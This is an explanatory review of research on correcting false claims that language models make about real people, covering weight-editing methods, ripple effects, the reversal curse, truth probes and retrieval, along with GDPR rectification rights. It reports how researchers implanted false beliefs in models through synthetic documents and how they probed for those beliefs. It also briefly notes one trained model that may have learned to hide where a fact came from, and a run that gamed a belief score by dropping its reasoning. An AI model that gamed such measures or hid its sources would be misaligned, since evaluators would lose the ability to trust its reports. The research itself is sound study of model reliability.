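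Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a model recognises a name, using sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a few active features out of thousands. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. At the last token of the name, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but not to LeBron James. Similar features appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

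When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-weight chat model, it declined to answer nearly every question. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models. They also found that the attention components that normally fetch facts from a name attend less to it when the name is unknown.

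This suggests how a story like the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen can arise. If something makes the model treat an unfamiliar name as familiar, it answers without having retrieved any facts about him and makes up details that fit a Norwegian man someone has asked about. But nobody has examined ChatGPT's internal states in his case, and the story included his real hometown and the right number of sons. So he may belong to the group that Ferrando and colleagues left out of their comparison, names about which a model has learned only a few facts.

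When a model makes up a claim, locate-and-edit methods have no stored fact to locate. Meng and colleagues traced only facts that the model normally got right. Tracing a crime that the model invented would at most show which internal states led to the claim on that occasion. Errors can also come from the process of answering. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some internal features to answers that swap one name for another, and others to answers with altered numbers. A model that swaps names in this way can make the error about anyone.

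ROME would still run on Holmen's name, because any name produces a key and the formula will attach a value to it. This may work well for replacing a fact such as his birth year, since the model would have no old birth year to interfere with the new one. It is much less promising for withdrawing a claim. An edit that makes the model unlikely to repeat the murder story leaves it just as likely to invent something else, such as a story about a different crime.

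Holmen needed the model to recognise that it didn't know him. An editor might try to strengthen the unknown-name feature whenever his name appears, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this as a correction. Strengthening it would probably also stop the model from repeating true things about him, a drawback shared by the block OpenAI offered Max Schrems. That may be acceptable for a man with no public role, but Berg would lose the two facts she wants kept, her profession and her evidence at the trial.

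### Edits spread through shared weights

The editing formulas already suggest that a correction spreads to similar keys, whether or not those keys have anything to do with its meaning. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measure of this that covers the whole model. For a question *q* and its answer *a*, the gradient ∇*P*(*a* | *q*) lists how much each weight would raise or lower the probability of the answer if someone increased it slightly. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts *x* and *y*:

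GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*a*ₓ | *q*ₓ), ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ))

A value of 1 means that the two facts depend on the weights in the same proportions, and 0 means that their gradients have no direction in common. A little calculus shows why this should matter. If training changes the weights by the first gradient multiplied by a small number *η*, the probability of the second answer changes by roughly

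*η* × ‖∇*P*(*a*ₓ | *q*ₓ)‖ × ‖∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ)‖ × GradSim(*x*, *y*)

When the similarity is close to zero, the second answer barely changes, even if it follows directly from the first. The formula assumes small steps along the gradient. Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT, which compute their changes differently, so experiments are needed to show whether the formula holds for them.

They tested both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with false edits from RippleEdits, mostly about popular subjects. The more similar the gradients of the edited fact and a dependent fact, the more the edit raised the probability of the dependent fact's new answer, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. They claim only a correlation, and part of it may come from the gap between two clusters of results, which they think are edits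 that worked and edits that didn't. Such a gap can raise the overall correlation even if the correlation within each cluster is weak.

Editing a fact about a person can lead to three kinds of failure. The running example is an edit that changes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian.

The first failure was that, after the edit, models also completed the negated sentence "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probabilities of the plain and negated statements rose together almost linearly, and their gradients were very similar. The paper's abstract links its failures to low gradient similarity, but for negation the paper reports high similarity, as one would expect if two contradictory sentences share the same weights. Because gradient similarity is symmetric, training on the negated sentence should affect the plain one too. An editor who trains a model on "Anna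 Berg was not convicted of fraud" could therefore make it more likely to continue "Anna Berg was convicted of" with "fraud". Qin and colleagues did not test this, but it is the obvious danger of withdrawing a claim by denying it. Kim, Koo and Lim report in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that unedited models, too, often miss the change in meaning when a question contains a negation.

In the second failure, which Qin and colleagues call over-ripple, the model gives the new object as the answer to other questions. Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria". The gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic", the correct answer after the edit, was. A birth year is less likely to cause this mistake, since "1971" is an odd reply to a question about languages, but the model could easily give it as the year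 Berg qualified or married.

The third failure appears when someone asks in another language. Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, in one language and questioned it in the other. The gradients for the two languages mostly had similarities near zero, and few of the corrected answers carried over. Baichuan is an old model, and newer ones may share more between languages. But Berg is Swedish, Holmen is Norwegian and Martin Bernklau is German, so a company that corrects their records in English should at least test the result in the language their neighbours speak.

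### "Who was convicted in the fraud case?"

A journalist who doesn't know Berg's name may ask the model who was convicted at the trial. If the model answers "Anna Berg", the correction has failed her at least as badly as if the model had called her a fraudster when asked about her by name.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that learning a fact in one order can leave a model ignorant of it in the other. They trained GPT-3 on invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, with 30 wordings of each fact. These are the shares of questions that the largest model answered correctly:

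| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description that had always followed the name in training, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Training on extra wordings of the facts didn't help, and neither did including examples of other facts in both orders. The model could, however, reverse a fact when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't identify Tom Cruise as her son.

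How the reversal curse affects Berg depends on the model's training texts. If every text put her name first, the curse may keep the journalist's question from ever bringing her up. If some reports began with the trial and ended with her name, the model may have learned the accusation separately in each order. Training it on "Anna Berg was only a witness" would then correct the accusation in only one order. This is an inference, because the experiments concern learning new facts, but ROME's formula supports it, since a question without her name doesn't produce her key.

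Researchers have since found several ways to weaken the curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reversed no text and instead added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions, up from almost none. They also proved that the added sentences are enough to break the curse in a one-layer model, assuming that opposite relations such as "husband" and "wife" point in exactly opposite directions inside it.

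Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence during training and had the models fill them in. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, a 4-billion-weight Gemma model scored 45.0% and BERT, an older kind of model that reads text in both directions, scored 86.4%. When the training never hid the name, so that the models never had to produce it, both scores fell to zero. The researchers then compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent step from one to the other, which suggests that the models had learned two separate facts.

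To change the answer to the journalist's question, an editor therefore needs training text in which a name is the answer. If the court convicted other people, the text can name them. If it acquitted everyone, the text has to say so, but "The person convicted was" is still awkward to complete because it calls for a name. The original fact also has to support the reversed question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce something that follows from it. "Anna Berg testified in the fraud case" doesn't support "The person in the fraud case is Anna Berg", and a model that has learned to reverse too freely might again treat her as the main figure in the case.

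### Two corrections to the same person

Berg has two complaints, but most experiments edit only one fact per person. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) collected 4,503 subjects with about five facts each and edited several facts about the same subject. On three models of up to 7 billion weights, ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET did clearly worse than when each edit was about a different subject, and later edits damaged earlier ones. Plain fine-tuning and two other methods showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with.

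The second correction to Berg can undo the first because both use almost the same key, which comes from her name. Duan and colleagues measured a cosine similarity close to 1 between such keys. A layer can return only one value for one key. Suppose the first edit makes it return (1, 1) for "Anna Berg", which leads to the answer 1971. If the second edit, about the conviction, changes that value to (3, 0), her new birth year survives only to the extent that (3, 0) preserves it.

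An editor could search for a single value that satisfies both prompts, but Duan and colleagues leave that fix to later work. Edits can still work despite the damage. ChainEdit often writes several facts about one subject, and its scores with MEMIT rose sharply.

An edit can also change the model's answers about facts that nobody meant to change. In the 2021 experiments by Hase and colleagues, the small model gave the same answer as before to 64% of randomly chosen questions about people after a single edit, but to only 48% of questions about other facts concerning the edited person. After ten edits in a row, it gave the same answer to only 7% of the questions about the edited person. Much of this was one wrong answer replacing another. On their trivia questions, about 96% of right answers stayed the same after an edit, compared with 75% of wrong ones. So the model's least reliable claims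 about Berg are the most likely to change when someone corrects her birth year, and new mistakes may well replace them.

### What happens to everyone else

Correcting a fact about one person can also make a model get facts about other people wrong. Shi took the facts each model got right before an edit and checked how many it still got right afterward. Some were of the same kind as the edited fact but about other subjects, such as other people's citizenships, and others were unrelated to the edited fact.

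| Share of facts kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, same kind of fact | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Plain fine-tuning, unrelated facts | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Shi's method, same kind of fact | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Shi's method, unrelated facts | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| AlphaEdit, same kind of fact | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| AlphaEdit, unrelated facts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

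After plain fine-tuning on one fact, the models lost more than half of the facts of the same kind that they knew about other subjects. Training 40 times on "Anna Berg was born in 1971" might similarly teach a model that people in general were born in 1971. Someone whose correct birth year was lost this way would have no reason to suspect that Berg's complaint was the cause. Shi's method loses less because it holds the model's knowledge of three other subjects fixed. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5, doing this for 30 subjects raised the share of facts kept from 0.64 to 0.80.

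AlphaEdit does far less damage, largely because its change applies to the edited name. For the same reason, its corrections don't reach questions that describe the person without naming them. Berg wants a correction that applies wherever people discuss her and doesn't affect anyone else, and neither method provides that.

These losses may be smaller when the new fact is true. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, Shi fine-tuned the model on true facts it had already learned, and its accuracy on the same kind of facts about others fell from 0.89 to 0.77. The scoring was different, and such facts give a model less to learn. A real correction probably falls between the two cases, since the fact is true but new to the model.

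### Which results apply to Berg

The findings that depend on how the methods work should carry over to a real correction of her birth year. ROME's key comes from her name whether the new year is true or false, so answers to questions that leave out her name will be as hard to change as they were with inserted falsehoods, and a second edit will interfere with the first. Fine-tuning also risks changing other people's birth years, though the size of that risk is uncertain.

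The percentages transfer less well to real corrections. Some of the failures with inserted falsehoods came from models that recalled the edit and then rejected it as fictional, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. That reason for rejecting an edit doesn't apply to 1971, which is true. RippleEdits scores for famous people also come from subjects with dozens of connected facts, while a model may have learned only three or four about Berg. Fewer dependent facts can then be wrong, but the correction also has fewer connections through which to spread. If 1961 was only a guess, her age and her place in the family may have been separate guesses, and the edit would have to create links between them that never existed.

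Very little of this evidence applies to the fraud claim, because none of the propagation tests withdraws a fact without replacing it. The results on negation and reversal suggest how a withdrawal could fail, but they come from experiments that inserted facts. A useful test would start with false accusations that models actually make about obscure people and reword the questions to find which accusations are stable. It would then withdraw those accusations and ask about prison terms, the trial and the treasurer's job. It would also have to count new accusations, because a check for the word "fraud" alone would miss a model that stopped calling Berg a fraudster and started calling her a thief.

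## Whether right answers show that the model holds the correction to be true

Suppose a corrected model passes every test described so far. It gives Anna Berg's birth year as 1971 and her age as 55, and it recommends her to a club that needs a treasurer. It might still treat 1971 only as what to say when asked about her, without holding it to be true. If a user then insisted on 1961, or told the model to ignore its recent training, it could return to the old year and everything that followed from it.

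Researchers try to tell these cases apart by arguing with the model and by examining its hidden states for signs that it treats a statement as true. Both approaches need an account of what counts as a belief.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside a language model for a pattern that marks sentences as true or false. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work with a model because it can't receive winnings. The more fully a pattern meets the paper's four standards, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

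| Standard | What it requires | What it would mean for Berg |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects the model should know | It works on famous people's birth years before anyone relies on it for hers |
| Coherence | Rewordings get the same mark, and a sentence and its negation get opposite ones | "Berg was born in 1971" reads as true and "Berg was not born in 1971" as false |
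| Uniformity | The same pattern works across subjects | A pattern found with sentences about cities also works for auditors |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern to produce its answers | Reversing the mark on her birth year changes the age it gives |

None of these is enough alone. In any usable set of test sentences, the true ones also tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online. One early method was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent as "this is true". Coherence also comes in degrees. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities it read from models' hidden states were rarely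 exactly coherent, though modest adjustments usually made them so.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that training a system to predict text doesn't rule out its having beliefs. They point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth at least some of the time. This doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a model may represent the world accurately but ask why its false states would count as mistaken. Experimenters can, however, measure how well a model tracks the truth.

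The standards describe a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs before a change in its weights, such as an edit, should relate to its beliefs afterwards. If an edit has changed what the model believes about Berg, the marks on the old year and on whatever followed from it should change, and the rest should stay. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating the odds that a belief is structured, given that the model answers both the fact and its neighbours correctly. But correct answers about neighbours don't prove that the belief is structured, because an editor may have written them in separately.

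### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues tested their implanted facts under several kinds of pressure. One of these facts was that Kansas voters in August 2022 passed an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, by 52% to 48%. Voters actually rejected the amendment.

In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The model trained on synthetic documents still answered that the amendment had passed. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the real result, as did a model that had the false account only in its prompt. Across all the facts, the instruction lowered belief only slightly in the document-trained models but substantially in the prompted ones.

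In another test, the researchers showed the document-trained model its own answer, said that a different model had written it, and asked what was false in it. The model raised a minor objection about the status of a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. Absurd facts did much worse on this kind of test. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

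The third test was a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to get the edited model to abandon the false claim. The document-trained models mostly kept defending the claim, except for some of the absurd facts, while the prompted models often abandoned it. The published Kansas debate is weaker evidence than these results suggest. The challenger mainly argues that a four-point margin is too thin to change the law so quickly, and a model could reject that poor argument without believing anything unusual about Kansas.

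A simulated web search that returned the true account reduced belief in the implanted one substantially, and more than argument did. But a search that returned the false account shifted the unedited model's beliefs about as much, so this may show only that models adopt the claims in documents they are given.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it noted that 350°F is the usual advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may never have rewarded models for questioning what they firmly believe. If so, the result reflects how models reason as much as how deeply they hold the fact.

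### Models that only pretend

A model could also keep its answer when challenged because it is pretending to believe it. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did this well on ordinary questions about the fact but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave up plausible false claims much more often than the document-trained model, which suggests that document training produces something other than pretence.

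Training can also lead a model to pretend. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the false facts. In their view, the training changed a role the model could play but not its ordinary answers. Gao and colleagues had seen something similar when their teacher model treated a bare statement of a new fact as a temporary instruction.

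An editor could make this mistake with Berg by training the model on conversations in which a developer orders it to say she was born in 1971.

### Ordinary truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state and estimates whether the sentence it has just processed is true. For a hidden state *h*, the usual kind computes

*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0, and leaves the model itself alone. In effect, *w* is a direction among the hidden states, and the probe measures how far a sentence lies along it.

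Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on layer 35 of the 70-billion-weight Llama, using 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as that a Colombian airline is a company. They checked that it worked on other simple statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classed the false version as true and the real version as false.

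By this measure, both synthetic documents and prompting succeeded with most facts apart from the absurd ones. But prompted models often drop a claim as soon as someone challenges it, so a good score on this probe can't show that a belief will last. At most, it shows what the model is treating as true at that point in the text.

Even that reading is open to doubt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may pick up how likely or coherent a statement is. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a problem that is worse for corrections. If a probe is trained only on sentences from situations where the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, it may have learned to detect either truth or the expected answer. More test sentences of the same kind won't reveal which, so the tester needs cases where the two answers differ. An implanted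 falsehood is such a case, but Berg's correction isn't, because 1971 is both her real birth year and the answer the editor trained the model to give.

There is better evidence that models use what these probes detect. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied errors, mostly about people, that unedited models made. Asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. They collected wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, then let it continue writing. None of the three models took back more than 26% of these answers.

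Probes trained on ordinary quiz questions were better at predicting which answers a model would retract than which were wrong. When the researchers shifted the hidden state at the last token of an answer towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, both right and wrong. Shifting it towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, at least for retraction.

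It also means that a model's belief while writing can contradict what it knows. A corrected model might answer 1971 when asked, but write 1961 in the middle of Berg's life story and then treat it as right.

### Probes trained to catch the implants

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The test also covered 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a new probe, at layer 15, to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. Unlike the ordinary probe, this one had seen other implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so it could learn any feature that implanted falsehoods share. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from simply detecting that a fact had been implanted through synthetic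 documents.

These probes detected most of the false facts. They missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. Those three are more relevant to Berg because the model had learned something different in training, yet the probes still did not distinguish the false claims from genuine knowledge inside the model.

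"Looked like" refers only to what a linear probe can detect at one layer of a fairly small model. Because the design is leave-one-out, when the probe misses an implanted falsehood, that shows only that the falsehood lacks whatever feature distinguishes the other implanted ones. It could still have a distinguishing feature of its own.

When a probe does flag an implanted fact, the result is just as hard to interpret. People often remember which facts they learned last week without doubting them, and Slocum and colleagues likewise caution that a difference in representation need not mean disbelief. When they removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training, only two of the five earlier events still largely escaped detection, so synthetic documents do leave a detectable trace that is separate from whether the fact is true. They also broke one of the stricter probes down into interpretable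 features. Some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would hope, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something sounded. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe had probably learned to use this difference. Documents about Berg would therefore be better without phrases such as "surprisingly, she was born in 1971".

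*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such doubts are hard to settle. Checking whether a model has adopted an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as finding out what any model believes, and nobody has an independent record of a model's beliefs to check the probe against.

### Counting words like "false"

Researchers can also test whether a model rejects a fact when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each fact placed before its document in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt and asked the model about them. After two rebuttals, including one that claimed authoritative sources said the opposite, the original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations,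 compared with 47% for the trained model. Models trained separately on documents about each fact resisted the rebuttals even better.

To look inside the model, they used a "Jacobian lens", a linear map that converts a hidden state from the middle layers into the form the model uses just before it produces a word. This gives a ranking of the words that the hidden state points towards. They counted how many of the top ten were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after the original model read a false fact, the count averaged 0.534, compared with 0.007 after a true one. For the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so it showed about as little sign of rejecting false facts as true ones.

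This could mean that the model accepted the facts, or that training had made it less likely to register any falsehood. Some evidence supports the second reading. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without the special marking, the count was 1.74 for the original model and at most 0.34 for the trained ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change the main results. Training on documents about a single fact also raised the average probability that models gave to an invented river, company or treaty being real, from under 1% to 34%. And among the facts given to the model trained only on documents, the count did not predict which ones it would defend (a correlation of 0.03).

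Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the share of facts that survived both rebuttals to 55%. But they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the source, and that training a model to score well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. In one of their failed runs, for example, the model reached a perfect belief score after it had almost stopped writing out any reasoning.

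Shi's editing method trains hidden states directly, so a state that ends up close to its target is also no evidence that the model believes the correction.

### A test for a corrected person

A matching test for someone like Berg would begin before the edit, with false claims that a model consistently makes about obscure people. A probe would have to class each claim as true. The probe should be trained partly on other people's birth years and convictions, and partly on negated sentences. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a useful check, which is to train the probe on three kinds of statement, such as translations and facts about cities, and test it on a fourth.

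After the edit, the same probe should class "Anna Berg was born in 1971" as true and "Anna Berg was born in 1961" as false. It should also class "Anna Berg is older than her brother" as false, although no training text mentioned the comparison. The tester would tell the model that its recent training was false and see whether it went back to answering 1961. Then, following Yang and Jia, the tester would shift the hidden state for her birth year and see whether the model gave a different age.

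Two comparison groups would help with the objections to probes. The first is people whose birth years the model already had right. The model would be retrained on documents about them in the same style, so that researchers don't mistake a trace of the style for doubt. The second is people about whom the model has learned only to pretend, which would provide cases where the trained answer differs from the believed one, as Berg's own case can't.

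The withdrawn fraud claim is harder to test, because probes have done worst on negated sentences. The probe should classify "Anna Berg was convicted of fraud", "Anna Berg served a prison sentence" and "Anna Berg was convicted of theft" as false. If it had learned only to reject sentences linking her to crime, it might also classify as false the true statement that she gave evidence at a fraud trial, so the test has to include that statement.

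None of these studies ran such a test. Yang and Jia worked with real errors about people, but they trained models to retract wrong answers and did not correct the stored facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts only as a control. Their false facts included a golfer's career decision and criminal charges against the mayor of Istanbul, which are close to Berg's case in subject. However, they never withdrew a false fact after implanting it.

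Outsiders could run only part of the test on a commercial chatbot. Arve Hjalmar Holmen or noyb can ask ChatGPT leading questions and argue with its answers, but they can't use a probe because that requires the model's hidden states, which only OpenAI has.

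## Whether reasoning in steps or looking facts up makes the stored fact unimportant

Most of the experiments so far tested a model that had to answer without reasoning in steps or looking anything up. In 2026, someone who wants to know about Anna Berg is more likely to ask an assistant that writes out its reasoning, searches the web and follows its developer's instructions. If her correct year of birth is already in the model's context, it may not matter that the weights still encode 1961. That would help companies, because adding a sentence to a database is far easier than changing a model.

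### The case for leaving the weights alone

In-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, was already the best method on RippleEdits in 2023. Cohen and colleagues opened the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, then asked the test question. For Berg, the prompt might begin "Imagine that 1971 would have been Anna Berg's year of birth". On LLaMA 7B, in-context editing beat ROME by an average of 29 points.

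Researchers also tested putting the corrected fact in the prompt of GPT-3, whose weights they could not access. On popular subjects, GPT-3 correctly answered 65.6% of the questions that describe the subject without naming it. AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights, later scored between 0% and 6% on questions of this kind. The comparison is rough because the models differ. A plausible reason for the gap is that an edit stored under a name depends on that name, while attention can reach a sentence in the prompt from any later word.

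GPT-3 did much worse on logical generalisation, at 31.0%, partly because it often declined to answer. It gave a reply like "unknown" to 49 of 100 sampled questions of this type. On LLaMA, non-answers made up 71% of the failures with in-context editing and 45% of those with ROME. Giving no age for Berg does her less harm than making one up.

Writing out the steps helps too. After ROME edits, GPT-J's score on MQuAKE's chained questions rose from 7.4% to 19.9% when Zhong and colleagues had it write out its reasoning. The unedited model stayed at about 40% on the original chains, so the written steps helped specifically with edited facts. Once a model has written "Anna Berg was born in 1971", it can read the year from the text in the next step, which is how models get around the two-hop curse.

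But unless the prompt or a search supplies Berg's birth year, the model takes it from its weights. If it writes "born in 1961", it will correctly calculate from that year that Berg is 65. Written reasoning therefore makes it more important that the edited fact itself is right, while making it less important that the edit spreads through the weights. Reasoning in writing also helps only if the model mentions the fact. If a club asks about Berg as a treasurer, the model might give wary advice without writing any step about a conviction.

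### Finding the correction and using it

Zhong and colleagues built a method called MeLLo that stores corrections as sentences outside the model. Suppose someone asks who was Sweden's prime minister in the year Anna Berg was born. The model first writes a simpler question, "In what year was Anna Berg born?", and tentatively answers 1961 from its weights. A search program then fetches the stored correction that most resembles the question. The correction contradicts the model's answer, so the model changes the year to 1971. It then writes a second question, asking who was prime minister in 1971, and answers Olof Palme. No stored correction contradicts this answer, so the model keeps it.

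The table shows the share of chained questions answered correctly. In the first and third columns, the memory held only the edits for one test case. In the other columns, it held the edits for thousands of cases.

| | Invented changes, one case | Invented changes, 3,000 cases | Real changes, one case | Real changes, 1,868 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, weights edited (MEMIT for invented changes, MEND for real ones) | 11.8% | 5.4% | 38.2% | 4.6% |
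| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

The second and fourth columns match the situation of a company with many complaints, where the search has to pick the right sentence out of thousands. GPT-3.5 did well on the real changes, perhaps because each question depended on only one of them. Many of the invented chains contain several edited facts, and missing any one makes the answer wrong. Correcting Berg's birth year is more like the real changes.

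Finding the correction only helps if the model can use it. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added worked examples to the prompt. Each example has a new fact, a question that depends on it, a "thought" that joins the facts one by one, and the answer. With five examples, Vicuna-7B answered 87.3% of MQuAKE's invented cases correctly. With only "Imagine that" and the new fact, it answered 20.6% correctly, and telling it to think step by step didn't help (20.0%).

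That is a very large gain, but the examples came from MQuAKE, so they showed the model how such questions are built. On RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5% with RippleCOT and 50.2% with MEMIT. The comparison with MeLLo is also doubtful, because the paper gives GPT-J's MeLLo score for single cases as 41.2% in one table and 20.3% in another.

A newer approach trains the model to reason from whatever correction the search returns. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, had other models write out the reasoning for about 3,000 edits, some stated as single facts and others contained in passages of text. They fine-tuned the model on this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. After this one round of training, new corrections need no further change to the weights. On CounterFact's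 false edits, the trained Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% when it received the retrieved fact without the training.

### When the stored fact and the retrieved fact disagree

The same Llama model that scored 55.1% reached 90.4% with another method that uses only the prompt, so much of the shortfall probably came from how the prompt presented the retrieved fact. The 55.1% score also doesn't separate cases where the model gave its old answer from cases where it failed in other ways, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary model prefers its stored fact to a retrieved one.

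Other recent experiments suggest that models readily accept information in their context but don't keep to it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues' models accepted search results whether they were true or false, and Sutradhar and Roger's untrained model almost always dropped a prompted fact after two rebuttals. Berg's correction is true, but a model whose weights favour 1961 is in a similar position because the prompt contradicts what it learned. A user who insists on 1961 might get the model to return to that year. The stored claim about an obscure person may be weaker than the facts in those experiments, in which case the correction would hold up better.

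Training a model to trust retrieved facts can worsen its performance on unrelated ones. After Fu and colleagues' training, Llama 3 passed 73% of the checks on unrelated facts in one benchmark, compared with 100% for methods that only changed the prompt. More trust in retrieved text also helps only when the text is right and the model reads it correctly. Copilot apparently misread Martin Bernklau's court reports.

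The old claim can also return whenever the correction isn't retrieved. The user may have turned search off, or the search may not match "the auditor who gave evidence at the fraud trial" with a stored sentence about Anna Berg. ChatGPT stopped repeating the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen once it could search the web, but the story might return in the same way.

Other companies may also have copies of the model. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to refer to models derived from an earlier model without a clear record of their origin. A falsehood in the original weights can pass into any number of these. An edit to those weights carries over only to copies made afterwards, and a note in one company's prompt doesn't carry over at all.

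### What the law requires

Two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, bear on Berg's case. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Examination of Right to Rectification complaints* quotes both. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay, taking into account what the data are for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for example with a supplementary statement. Berg could ask for her birth year to be corrected. She might ask for completion if an answer is true but misleading because it links her to the fraud trial without saying she was a witness.

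Lawyers disagree about whether these duties apply to the model itself or only to its outputs. Hamburg's data protection authority thinks a model contains no personal data, so it lets people exercise their rights only against the outputs of the system built around the model. Christakis defends this approach in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A system can check for an approved removal request before it answers a question about someone, and he expects that filters may one day remove a single false statement without blocking everything else. He thinks requiring changes to the model itself would be costly and could hold back innovation in Europe.

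Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, think Hamburg's data protection authority has misunderstood the technology. The authority argued that a model stores only fragments of names, such as "Mü" and "ller". Binns and Edwards reply that GPT-4 treats "Müller" as one token, and that the model represents the name differently depending on the surrounding words, often precisely enough to pick out one person. They also argue that weights can contain personal data even though people can't read them, just as encrypted data remain personal data for anyone who holds the key.

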